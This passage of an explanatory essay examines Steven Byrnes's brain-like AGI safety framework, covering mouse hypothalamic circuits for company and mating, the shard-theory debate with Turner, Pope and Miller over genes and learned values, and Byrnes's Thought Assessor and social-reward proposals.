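That is roughly 0.03% of the genome's capacity. The genome could clearly specify a lot of innate wiring between cell types using little of its capacity, although it doesn't contain a literal table of this kind.

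Much of that wiring may have nothing to do with goals. The brainstem also controls breathing, heartbeat, swallowing and posture, and one of the most varied places in the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues is a part of the medulla that helps control chewing. Other highly varied places, such as the lateral hypothalamus, are involved in motivation. Yao and colleagues suggest that these regions have so many dedicated cell types because they carry out survival functions, including feeding, reproduction and keeping the metabolism stable. These functions include both drives and bodily maintenance.

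The raw counts also exaggerate the difference between regions, because cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem differ from one another in fewer genes than those in the cortex do. Yao and colleagues warn that some clusters may not be true cell types, and Langlieb and colleagues don't know which clusters are fixed in development and which depend on an adult's experience.

In 26 of Yao and colleagues' clusters, most or all of the cells came from one sex. These clusters were mostly in the hypothalamus, the hindbrain and nearby parts of the amygdala and pallidum. Male and female mice differ in how they mate, fight and care for young, so some of these cells may well serve those instincts. But researchers have to switch a cell type on and off to find out what it does.

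### Hunger and company

Hunger is the standard example of a drive in the hypothalamus. Neurons there that produce a molecule called AgRP promote hunger, and nearby neurons that produce POMC promote fullness. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard looked for a similar pair of neuron groups that controls the need for company.

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. When they reunited the mice, those that had been alone longer spent more time in contact. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days alone. The researchers then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. Some neurons there were active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when her companion returned, while others did the opposite.

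To test what these "isolation neurons" and "reunion neurons" do, the team used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can control them with light. Most of the experiments used six to eleven mice.

| Manipulation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Switching on isolation neurons in mice that lived in a group | The mice sought more contact |
| Switching on isolation neurons before a reunion | More contact afterwards, and longer stimulation had a larger effect |
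| Switching off isolation neurons in mice kept alone | Less contact on reunion |
| Switching on reunion neurons in mice kept alone | Less contact on reunion |
| Switching off reunion neurons during a reunion | No increase in contact |

Switching off the reunion neurons did not prolong contact, as it should have if they alone satisfied the need for company. The method may have missed some of these neurons, or the brain may have other ways of registering that an animal has had enough company.

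Mice also avoided a chamber where the researchers switched on their isolation neurons and preferred one where their reunion neurons were switched on. This looks much more like a drive, because being alone is unpleasant in itself and the animal can learn what makes the feeling stop. A simple reflex to approach other mice would not explain these preferences.

The isolation neurons have several separate effects, as Byrnes's hunger rule does. When the researchers stimulated only the neurons' connections to the habenula, a region that processes unpleasant events, mice avoided the place where they received the stimulation but ate and socialized normally. Stimulating the connections to the area that controls appetite made mice eat less without bothering them in any obvious way.

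The circuit seems to detect company largely by touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but not touch them, wanted as much contact after three days as mice that had been alone. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced this need, but running through a bare tunnel did not. While mice ran through the cloth tunnel, more than 90% of their isolation neurons became less active. Cloth can therefore partly substitute for a companion in this strain, so the circuit seems to follow the kind of crude rule that Byrnes expects a genome to use. Isolated mice of another common strain, which sought less contact when reunited, showed no preference for the cloth tunnel.

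### Mating

Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, stimulated a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area, also in the hypothalamus, of male mice. The stimulated males sang their courtship song even when alone. They mounted anything of suitable size that they touched, whether a female, another male, a ball or a toy mouse.

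Mounting again required touch. The males still mounted in the dark, but not when the researchers numbed their faces. Stimulation that stopped just before contact did not make them mount either. Some part of the brain had to combine the sexual drive with the feeling of touching something.

To find the place, the researchers held each mouse's head still while a robotic arm brought an object to its face. They recorded 2,300 neurons in nine regions. In one small nucleus of the thalamus, about 40% of the neurons were clearly more active when stimulation and contact came together than during either one alone, compared with 5% to 15% elsewhere. Most of these cells were also superadditive, which means:

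response to both together > response to stimulation alone + response to contact alone

Suppose a cell fires 4 times a second during stimulation and 6 times a second during contact. If it simply added the two, it would fire 10 times a second when they came together. If it fired 20 times a second instead, it would be superadditive. Such a cell responds strongly to an ordinary touch only when the male is ready to mate. Further experiments showed that a set of neurons in this nucleus is necessary for normal mounting and can promote it.

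The location fits poorly with Byrnes's model, which treats the thalamus mainly as part of the cortex's learning system. But Yao and colleagues found that some neurons in the same nucleus group genetically with midbrain neurons, and suggest that they may have migrated from the midbrain. If these neurons include the cells that combine drive and touch, those cells would fit the Steering Subsystem better than their location suggests.

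*Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles* describes older experiments in female rats, in which damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus abolished sexual receptivity and electrical stimulation of the same area produced it. Together with the results on hunger and company, these findings are strong evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus can create specific motives.

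### How much do these circuits learn?

Innate circuits can still change. In 2020, Stefanos Stagkourakis and colleagues let male mice win a series of fights. Winning strengthened a connection from the edge of the amygdala to neurons in the hypothalamus that promote attack. Artificially weakening the connection reduced the effect of the victories on later aggression. About a quarter of the mice didn't become more aggressive after winning, and in these mice the connection didn't strengthen.

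Byrnes calls such changes "idiosyncratic mutable variables". In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he compares them to the numbers a video game uses to track a player's health and inventory. A circuit that counts victories may need just one such number. In another of his examples, a circuit in the hypothalamus permanently increases rats' appetite for salt after they repeatedly run dangerously short of it.

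His distinction doesn't depend on chemistry, because the same kind of change at a synapse could serve either purpose. He says that every real case he has looked at has fallen clearly on one side, but he doesn't claim that the line is sharp in principle.

The distinction is easier to test than Byrnes's reply about cortical settings, because researchers could estimate how many numbers change independently. If the thousands of synapses in the connection that winning strengthens always strengthen together, they store one number. If different synapses strengthen depending on the opponent or the place, the hypothalamus may be learning to recognize individual enemies, which would be much closer to learning from scratch. Measuring the connection's average strength can't distinguish these possibilities. The known examples fit his view, but researchers found them by looking for simple changes, and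 more complicated ones would be harder to notice.

### What the cortex and amygdala contribute

The circuits in the hypothalamus receive input from other parts of the brain. Liu and colleagues traced the inputs to the isolation neurons and found 12 source areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the medial amygdala.

The medial amygdala helps determine which mates an animal prefers. *Neural and Hormonal Control of Sexual Behavior*, a review, reports that neurons there respond differently to signals from males and females, and that experience shapes the difference. Damage to the region disrupts this preference in both sexes. These findings fit Byrnes's view fairly well, since he puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem and expects it to connect learned information with innate drives.

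The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis is harder to classify. It belongs to the extended amygdala, a band of tissue next to the hypothalamus. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* reports that silencing certain neurons there suppresses both mating and aggression in male mice. It also describes an experiment in which stimulating such neurons with light made female mice that had not been attacking pups kill them. The mice went back to caring for pups when the light was turned off.

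Damage to this nucleus impairs both a male rodent's sniffing of a partner and copulation, whereas damage to the medial preoptic area affects only copulation, according to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*. A male can therefore stay interested in a partner after losing the part of the hypothalamus where Salay and colleagues triggered mounting. Other parts of the hypothalamus might maintain that interest, or it might arise in the extended amygdala itself.

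Gene activity doesn't show a clean border either. Yao and colleagues found that neurons at the front of the hypothalamus closely resemble those in the extended amygdala, and put both in one continuous group. Byrnes's border between the two subsystems runs through the middle of that group. He could move some of this tissue to the Steering Subsystem without weakening his theory much, but then "mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem" would less accurately describe where researchers should look for human drives.

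Animals without a cortex provide a more drastic test. In the 1920s, Philip Bard found that cats still flew into a rage after he removed the cortex and nearly everything else in front of the hypothalamus. Their coordinated rage disappeared when he also removed the back part of the hypothalamus. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still eat, drink and play-fight, though less skillfully. In 2007, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker described several children born with almost no cortex who smiled, laughed and fussed, and who seemed to prefer familiar people.

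These cases show that quite a lot of motivation survives without the cortex, but they are less informative about where all motivation comes from. The rats kept their striatum, which Byrnes counts as part of the Learning Subsystem, and the children often have small remnants of cortex. More importantly, a drive that needed the cortex would disappear with it, so animals without a cortex can't show whether the cortex normally supplies some motives of its own.

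One reader asked Byrnes why he would place a drive like curiosity in the hypothalamus or brainstem. If the brain rewards an animal for finding something surprising, the reader reasoned, the surprise presumably comes from predictions that the cortex makes. Byrnes replied that signals from the cortex and striatum certainly contribute to reward. He added that when a connection between two regions does something specific, it is a little arbitrary which region to credit, though in the examples he had seen it made more sense to credit the brainstem or hypothalamus.

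That answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim less specific about anatomy. The safety argument about non-human goals needs only an innate source of motivation, anywhere in the brain, that designers could leave out or replace. Byrnes's plan to copy kindness depends more on location, because neuroscientists have to look in the right place to map the circuits involved.

### Is this the triune brain again?

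Paul MacLean's triune brain, which Carl Sagan helped to popularize, had three layers that supposedly evolved one after another. Byrnes groups the same structures differently:

| Structure | MacLean's layer | Byrnes's subsystem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neocortex | New brain | Learning |
| Hippocampus and amygdala | Limbic system | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic system | Steering |
| Striatum | Reptilian brain | Learning |
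| Brainstem | Reptilian brain | Steering |

The first of the triune brain model's two main faults was that it got evolutionary history wrong. The earliest vertebrates already had a pallium, the tissue that became the neocortex, hippocampus and part of the amygdala in mammals, so evolution did not add a new brain on top of a finished reptilian one. Byrnes's account avoids this mistake. He suspects that the fruit fly's mushroom body and the human cortex descend from the same ancestral structure, which would make his own division of the brain about 700 million years old, older than the vertebrates. He admits to knowing little about that ancestor.

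The second fault was that MacLean's layers made little sense as functional units. Byrnes's grouping is better because he sorts structures by whether they learn from scratch, a stated criterion that experiments can test. His grouping separates the hypothalamus from the hippocampus, which MacLean put together. It also separates the cerebellum from the pons and medulla, even though all three grow from the hindbrain in the embryo, but Byrnes's argument doesn't require the grouping to match embryonic development.

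Some of the old theory's appeal came from the idea that people use reason to resist primitive urges. Byrnes rejects that idea too, as he did in his reply to Hawkins. He thinks a person who resists a slice of cake is weighing one innate drive against another.

His theory does share MacLean's assumption that one border separates two kinds of work. The extended amygdala is the best reason to doubt that the border is sharp.

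### Intelligent people with unusual social motives

Byrnes cites several kinds of people as evidence that an AGI could do without human social motives. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, two of whom he has known well. They understood language, science and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. They could also give the right answers about honor and justice, but honor and justice didn't motivate them. He also mentions an attempt to teach empathy to psychopaths, in a class that one of the teachers described as "a finishing school". It seems only to have made them better at faking empathy.

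These are anecdotes about people described as "high-functioning", who are by definition already intelligent. They would be weak evidence that sociopathy has no effect on intelligence, but Byrnes needs to show only that a person can be intelligent without certain social motives, and a few clear cases are enough for that.

The autistic people he mentions are a weaker example. Many of them want friends and care intensely about fairness, even if they find other people hard to read. Autism therefore shows that general intelligence is compatible with different social motives, but not that it is compatible with having none.

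Byrnes also cites SM, a woman who lost both amygdalae to a rare disease and who, he says, more or less lacks negative social emotions. Her intelligence is in the normal range, so she too is evidence that intelligence doesn't require some social emotions. But Byrnes puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so her condition can't show that the missing emotions come from the hypothalamus or brainstem. A later experiment is more helpful on that point. SM was famous for not fearing snakes or horror films, but in 2013 researchers reported that she panicked when she breathed air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, so something outside her amygdalae could evidently still produce fear.

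Damage to the cortex can also change social motives. Some adults with injuries to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex keep a normal IQ but show much less guilt and concern for others. Byrnes could explain this as a broken link between what these people know and their innate reactions, but we would expect the same symptoms if the cortex itself produced concern for others.

None of these people lacks every social drive. Byrnes notes that sociopaths are still more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. They also grew up among people who talked to them, and presumably they paid attention to faces and voices as babies. Intelligence may survive the loss of any one social drive without being able to survive the loss of all of them. The cases are therefore good evidence that an AGI could be intelligent without compassion or guilt. They are much weaker evidence that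 it could learn everything it needs without any interest in people, and Byrnes leaves open the possibility that it would need a drive to pay attention to people.

### From mice to friendship and justice

Byrnes argues in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* that researchers have found small groups of cells for parenting and sociability in the rodent hypothalamus as successfully as they have for aggression. He fully expects the same to be true of people.

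The mouse experiments support part of this. They show that a need for company can be a drive in its own right, like hunger, without the animal having to work out that company is useful. They also show that genes affect the drive's strength. Liu and colleagues tested six strains of mice, which differed greatly in how much contact they sought after being alone. In the more sensitive of the two strains they recorded from, the isolation neurons were also more active. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that people with unusual social motives have the usual circuits set to unusual strengths.

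The findings may not hold even for all mice. Liu and colleagues used only females, because isolated males tend to fight or mate when they meet another mouse. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (Zhao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) reports effects that depended on the animals' sex and on the situation.

Friendship also involves more than a need for company. If Ana is lonely in her new town, phoning an old friend may make her feel better, even though nobody has touched her and a stranger wouldn't have helped as much. Her loneliness might still come from the hypothalamus, but then the hypothalamus must receive some learned signal that lets it respond to a particular person's voice.

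Prairie voles are a closer comparison, since they form lasting bonds with one partner. *Sexual coordination in a whole-brain map of prairie vole pair bonding* reports that, as pairs form, activity occurs across a wide network that includes reward circuits, the hypothalamus and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. Communication between the preoptic area and the amygdala may help maintain the bond afterwards. Attachment to an individual thus seems to involve both of Byrnes's subsystems, as he would expect, but the map alone can't show which one supplies the motive.

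The desire for justice is further from anything researchers have triggered in a mouse. People can want justice for strangers they will never meet, and will sometimes give up food, company and safety to get it. Here Byrnes argues more generally that someone who is repeatedly asked why they want to pay off a debt must eventually reach something they want for its own sake. He adds that a cortex that only learns to predict its inputs can discover facts about the world but not what ought to be the case.

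The argument shows that Ana must want some things for their own sake, but not that all of those things are innate. After years of reward, she might come to value for its own sake a goal that began as a means to something else, much as Pope and Turner describe the growth of a friendship shard. Byrnes's claim could still be true of how her goals began, because innate rewards would have started the process. But researchers who mapped every circuit in her hypothalamus might then find what made her care about fairness as a child without finding anything that corresponds to her sense of justice now.

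## How can genes shape values if concepts are learned?

Innate drives alone can't explain why Ana cares about one particular friend. Suppose the friend writes that Ana was brave to move to a new town. Some pattern of active neurons in Ana's cortex represents the friend, the move and the compliment, and that pattern makes her feel good. If Ana learned all of these concepts from scratch, her genome couldn't have wired those neurons to a circuit for pleasure, because the neurons that would represent the concepts weren't fixed in advance.

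A rough location in the cortex would not be enough for genes to single out a learned concept. In an example from Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you are cute feels very different from hearing that Fang does, but both messages contain the same kinds of information and presumably involve the same areas of the cortex.

Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, after the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how abstract symbols connect to what they stand for. Saying that Ana learned the connection doesn't explain much, because a learning algorithm needs a signal indicating when it is right, and the brain has to produce that signal somehow. Byrnes thinks the problem has a solution, but in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) he admits that it might not, in which case the cortex can't learn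 from scratch.

### Turner's argument

Turner reached a similar problem in 2022 by comparing the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees but can't know before training how the AI will represent them. Turner argued that the genome is in the same position with respect to death:

1. People learn the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form in a predictable set of neurons.
2. An innate circuit can detect thoughts about death only if it connects to those neurons.
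3. The genome can specify connections only between places that are predictable in advance.

The genome therefore can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes the person afraid. Turner drew the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, of cheating on a partner, and of another person's higher status. The senses are different, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places. A genome could wire a detector for cute faces to those cells and have it trigger a reward.

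Premise 1 is the most doubtful. Concepts might form in reliable positions relative to one another, as face patches do in monkeys. Turner answered that people blind from birth have very differently organized brains. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person, yet blind people care about others. This answer depends on how much the cortex reorganizes after blindness, which Makin and Krakauer think other researchers have exaggerated. Byrnes makes a safer point. He accepts that most people's concepts of death might be in the same place to within a millimeter, but doubts that they involve the same individual neurons.

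In 2022, Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at between 3% and 8%. In October 2024, Turner raised the estimate to 30% because of a machine-learning method called gradient routing. Engineers use it to choose roughly which part of a network will learn from which data, so they have some idea where a concept will form before the network learns it. Nobody has shown that the genome does anything similar in the cortex, but the method makes premise 1 seem less likely to hold for all learning systems.

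If the genome does attach values to learned concepts, engineers might be able to copy the method in AI. If it doesn't, then people came to care about their families without anything in the genome referring to families, and perhaps an AI could acquire values in the same indirect way. Turner also allowed that the genome may have a solution that engineers can't copy.

### Shard theory's assumptions

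Turner and Pope took the indirect route seriously, and it became shard theory. They made three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex starts out with essentially random local connections.
- The brain learns by predicting its own inputs, which machine-learning researchers call self-supervised learning.
- The brain also learns by reinforcement.

Crude innate rewards then build up values such as the friendship shard. According to CHAI's summary, the brain also generalizes the thoughts that led to a reward, so a joke that went well with one friend could affect how a person behaves with others.

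Turner has said the best way to refute shard theory is to refute its assumptions. If the brain did no reinforcement learning, the theory would fail. It could hold even if local connections in the cortex were not random, since rewards could still shape a cortex with some innate content. But Turner would then wonder what else evolution had put there, and would rely less on the theory.

### Miller's objection

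In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued that shard theory was close to the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. He thought Turner had misunderstood how evolution works. In his view, genes that happen to build better hearts spread without any need for the genome to locate the valves in a finished heart, and genes that happen to build brains with a useful fear of death can spread in the same way.

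Turner agreed that evolution can select for people who avoid dying. The disagreement is over what the selected genes do while a brain develops. One commenter contrasted the fear of death with blinking. The genome can specify a small blink circuit that works in any baby, but no baby is born afraid of death in the abstract. The genes behind that fear must therefore act through a process that includes learning what death is.

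Miller's main evidence came from behavior genetics, which studies why people differ. Heritability is the share of the differences in a population that comes from genetic differences:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences / total variation

Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. In the simplest method:

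heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If scores on a political questionnaire had a correlation of 0.6 in identical twins and 0.4 in fraternal twins, their heritability would be 0.4. Miller cited these figures, among many others:

| Trait | Heritability |
| --- | --- |
| Average of 17,804 human traits, from over 14 million pairs of twins | 0.49 |
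| Political values | about 0.40 |
| The "Big Five" personality traits | about 0.40 |
| Obesity | about 0.45 |
| Intelligence in infancy | about 0.20 |
| Intelligence in adulthood | about 0.80 |
| Average of behavioral traits in other animals | 0.24 |

He also listed findings that religious belief, sensitivity to injustice, food preferences and ways of raising children are heritable. In most studies, growing up in the same family had surprisingly little lasting effect.

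Heritability also often rises with age. Miller argued that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. His clearest example is intelligence, which isn't a value. A closer example is helpful and considerate behavior, which became more heritable in children between ages two and seven. But he also cited an analysis of 24 personality studies in which heritability fell slightly with age, so it doesn't rise for all the traits that most resemble values.

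Miller's last line of evidence came from the cortex. Brain scans of relatives show that genes affect its structure and activity in every region. In one study of the connections among 39 cortical regions, genes mattered more than a shared upbringing. The pattern of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers, is also heritable across the cortex. Miller thought this evidence directly contradicted the assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out random.

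### How genes could act without finding a concept

Heritability measures differences between people, while Turner's argument is about how anyone comes to have a value at all. A trait's heritability doesn't show whether genes specify it. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers because of their genes, but the heritability of having ten fingers is low, because most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. One commenter pointed out that playing basketball is probably heritable because height is, but nobody thinks the genome contains a representation of basketball.

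Pope was surprised that Miller read shard theory as a blank-slate view. His own rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included. He and Turner meant the theory to describe how genes can influence values, and it made no particular prediction about how strongly they do. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which seems to be heritable even though there was little selection pressure for algebra circuits. Genes could instead affect how fast certain brain areas learn, or how their neurons are connected at first.

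Byrnes already knew about twin studies and found them convincing. To explain why heritability rises with age, he described a hypothetical girl, Alice, whose innate reward function would attract her to authoritarian ideas. As a sheltered child she never hears any, so she can't have authoritarian opinions. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and the ideas appeal to her as soon as she comes across them. People with similar reward functions would gradually arrive at similar opinions and ways of life. The most important part of the explanation is missing, because Byrnes admitted that he had no idea what kind of reward function could have this effect.

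Reward functions can also change without learning. Sex drive rises at puberty, for example, and a gene that affects it would have little influence on behavior before then.

He and Turner replied that the brain scans show differences in layout and settings. A heritable pattern of myelin doesn't mean the genome specifies how to recognize a dog. This seems right, and it fits the evidence that cortical areas differ genetically before an animal has seen anything. But the layout set by genes still makes some things easier to learn than others, so the replies don't show that genes influence values only through reward.

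Part of the disagreement was about the word "values", which Byrnes thinks Pope and Turner use for what he would call desires. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and perhaps 5,000 other things, and there obviously isn't a gene for each. But genes that affect taste help explain why he likes the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty help explain why he likes the river. He would not call a person's innate rewards crude. He guesses that a full description of them would take thousands of lines of code, and that a description of everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

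### What would separate the two views?

Miller explained that evolutionary psychologists have long expected mental development to depend on the environment as well as the genome. It can depend on things every child encounters, such as solid objects, gravity and other people, just as lung growth depends on oxygen in the air. A value could therefore develop in almost everyone, and evolution could have shaped it, even though each person has to learn the concepts involved.

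The remaining disagreement is over whether genes ever connect a value to a concept more directly than through reward signals and general settings for learning. More heritability figures won't help, because both views predict them. Some other observations would:

- **Exposure or age.** If Byrnes is right about Alice, political views should become more heritable when people start to choose their own company and reading. If the rise came at the same age in people who stayed sheltered, that would suggest circuits that mature on their own schedule.
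- **What the genes do.** Researchers could trace the genetic variants linked to a moral attitude. Variants that mostly act in the hypothalamus and brainstem, or that change how fast the cortex learns, would fit the replies to Miller. A variant that built a cortical circuit for detecting cheats, in an animal with no experience of cheating, would count heavily against them. In 2022 Miller agreed that good studies of this kind did not yet exist for political, religious and moral values.
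- **Dangers with no sensory sign.** Turner imagined an undercurrent that frogs can learn to recognize but that has no distinctive look, sound or feel. If frogs feared it as soon as they could recognize it, before it had ever hurt them, the genome would have reached a learned concept. Turner invented the example to make another point as well: biologists notice the instincts that animals have, and seldom notice useful ones that evolution failed to produce.
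- **Blocking the reward.** Experimenters could silence a suspected reward circuit while young animals grow up. An attachment that formed anyway must have had some other source.

### The Thought Assessor

Turner's argument leaves one possibility open. The genome can't find a learned concept, but it could build a learning circuit that finds the concept by itself and reports on it along a fixed route. This is Byrnes's proposal for the Thought Assessor, which works roughly like this:

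1. Many neurons in the cortex connect to the Thought Assessor. Byrnes expects most Thought Assessors to be in the striatum or in nearby structures such as the amygdala.
2. Each Thought Assessor also receives one innate signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps, for crying or for running away.
3. The Thought Assessor combines its cortical inputs into a prediction of what that signal will be a fraction of a second later.
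4. The signal arrives. If the prediction was too low, the connections from the active inputs become stronger, and if it was too high they become weaker. Inputs that don't help lose their influence.
5. The prediction travels back to the innate circuit, which can respond to it.

The genome only has to specify which innate signal trains the circuit and where the circuit's output goes, and both are in predictable places. The cortical neurons in between can represent anything.

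*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* applies this to newly hatched geese, which follow whatever suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, normally their mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a simple detector in the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus responds to anything roughly mother-like. During those three hours, its signal trains a Thought Assessor to recognize whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, so the Thought Assessor keeps responding to that particular goose or boot, and other innate circuits can reward the gosling for staying close to it. This lets the genome attach a value to an individual it could not have specified in advance. Byrnes finds this plausible but says he hasn't read the research on imprinting closely enough to know whether it is true.

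In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a thought alone can trigger a real reaction because the Steering Subsystem acts on predictions when it has no better information. Suppose a person sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. The innate spider detector stops responding, so an ordinary learner would soon learn that closing its eyes makes spiders harmless. In Byrnes's account, the Thought Assessor still predicts fear because the person knows the spider is there. The innate circuit acts on that prediction and produces real fear, which makes the prediction correct, so the person doesn't unlearn it.

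The innate circuit can also override the prediction. Byrnes illustrates this with psychiatrist David Burns's story about being terrified of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away, which took about 15 minutes. On Byrnes's reading, an innate circuit eventually ended the alarm because nothing was happening, and the resulting error retrained the Thought Assessor. Byrnes concedes that this feels like speculation on top of speculation.

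### From tickling to jokes

Many biologists think laughter evolved to show that a fight is only play. In *Asterisk*, Marblestone describes Byrnes's proposal that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. Marblestone also writes that researchers tickled rats and found circuits involved in their laughter.

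Suppose a baby called Leo has a Thought Assessor for laughter with just three inputs from the cortex. One is active when someone touches his ribs, one when something alarming turns out to be harmless, and one when he is in the kitchen. All three connections start with a strength of zero. The Thought Assessor's prediction is the sum of the strengths of the active connections. After each event, the strength of every active connection changes by half the error, which is the innate laughter signal minus the prediction.

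| Event | Active inputs | Prediction | Innate signal | Touch | Harmless alarm | Kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His father tickles him in the kitchen | All three | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| His sister plays peekaboo in the bedroom | Harmless alarm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| His father washes him in the kitchen sink | Touch, kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last three columns show the strength of each connection after the event. The bath made Leo's Thought Assessor predict laughter that didn't happen, which removed the false connections to touch and to the kitchen. If the same three events happen again, the connection to harmless alarm rises to about 0.94 and the other two end at zero.

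Years later, someone tells Leo a joke that seems to be heading for disaster but ends in a misunderstanding. Nobody has touched him, and his innate circuit can't process a joke's meaning. But the joke activates the input for harmless alarm, so the Thought Assessor predicts laughter at 0.75 or more. If the innate circuit acts on predictions above 0.5, Leo laughs. His laughter is then a new training signal, which connects other features of the joke, such as the teller's voice, to laughter too.

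The example generously assumes that Leo's cortex already had a single pattern that was active during tickling, peekaboo and the joke. A real cortex might represent them so differently that nothing learned from one would carry over to the others. Byrnes expects the learning to extend gradually, through increasingly abstract kinds of threat and embarrassment, but nobody has tracked this in a child's brain.

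A 2012 computational model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman shows that a simple innate cue could in principle lead to a more abstract concept. They proposed that babies have an innate detector for events in which one object makes another move. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so the baby can use the detector to learn to recognize hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the baby can then use hands to learn to work out where someone is looking.

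### Flies and songbirds

If brains have many Thought Assessors, they should also have many separate training signals, as fruit flies do. Marblestone reports that a fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each responding to its own combination of the fly's internal state and some external events. Each kind sends its signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body. This one learning structure therefore receives about 20 training signals in parallel, and Byrnes proposes the same arrangement on a larger scale.

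A fly's mushroom body learns mostly about smells, though, and 20 is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors that Byrnes expects in people. In 2020 researchers also found that some of the neurons that carry signals out of the mushroom body receive other inputs, apparently without the usual random mixing. Those inputs might give the circuit some useful behavior before it has learned anything. A baby could similarly be born with a rough flinch that learning later improves. Byrnes accepts such head starts because nearly all the information in the adult circuit would still come from learning. But each one is a small case of genes wiring a learning circuit directly, so it also supports a milder version of Miller's view.

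Songbirds provide better evidence that a reward signal can depend on something learned. A young bird listens to an adult, remembers the song, and practices it thousands of times. While it practices, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, this response to errors is suppressed, and it performs the song as it already knows it.

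The genome can't contain a particular tutor's song, yet the bird's brain must compare its own notes with that song and turn the result into a training signal. Evolution has therefore solved the symbol grounding problem at least once, but the experiments don't show that the solution involves a Thought Assessor. Marblestone thinks the bird first learns something like a Thought Assessor for how well two songs match. However, a specialized circuit for comparing sounds could produce the same dopamine responses, and it would be a much less useful model for how people come to value justice.

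### Sympathy and approval

Human social feelings are harder to explain, because another person's happiness is not directly visible or audible. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests how the brain could detect it:

1. Innate detectors respond to a face, a voice or a person's way of walking. They switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that means, in effect, "I am thinking about a person".
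2. A Thought Assessor learns to predict this signal, so it can also come on when the person is absent.
3. The signal briefly draws attention away from the thinker's own bodily sensations.
4. Other Thought Assessors have learned to recognize pleasure or distress from the thinker's own experience. For a fraction of a second, they respond to how the other person seems to feel.
5. The Steering Subsystem combines this reading with the signal from step 1 and produces a reward or a punishment.

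Whether the result is a reward depends on whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and its size depends on how important the encounter feels. A simplified version is:

reward = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose Ana likes her neighbor and her boss, and both look upset, at −2. If the importance is 1 for the neighbor and 3 for the boss, she receives −2 and −6. If she saw her boss as an enemy, she would instead receive +6 and enjoy seeing the boss upset.

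Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly when someone turns to face you or makes eye contact, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. A person therefore learns to want others to be pleased with her, as well as to be pleased in general. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's effects into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
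| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward doesn't always make people kind. Another person's distress is unpleasant, and you can escape the feeling by helping, but also by looking away or persuading yourself that the sufferer is unimportant, hostile or not fully human. Byrnes argues that people don't look away more often partly because of approval reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine others admiring their compassion. An engineer who copied only the sympathy reward might build a machine that learned to avoid noticing suffering.

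In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that empathy needs no special circuits because it follows naturally from learning about reward. In his view, a brain that has learned to find its own pain bad will also react to the thought of someone else's pain, because the two thoughts are similar. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to separate similar things. For example, many people like feta and dislike tofu, though the two look alike. If seeing other people's injuries never leads to an injury of its own, a good learner should stop reacting to them. He therefore thinks that lasting empathy requires an innate circuit that keeps producing real rewards and punishments. His reply is convincing about an ideal learner with plenty of experience, but we don't know how completely the human brain learns to make such distinctions.

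Animal experiments don't yet show which of these accounts is right. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and will free trapped rats they are friendly towards. Byrnes notes that his circuit might explain this, but so might a much simpler rule, such as an innate liking for the sound of a happy rat.

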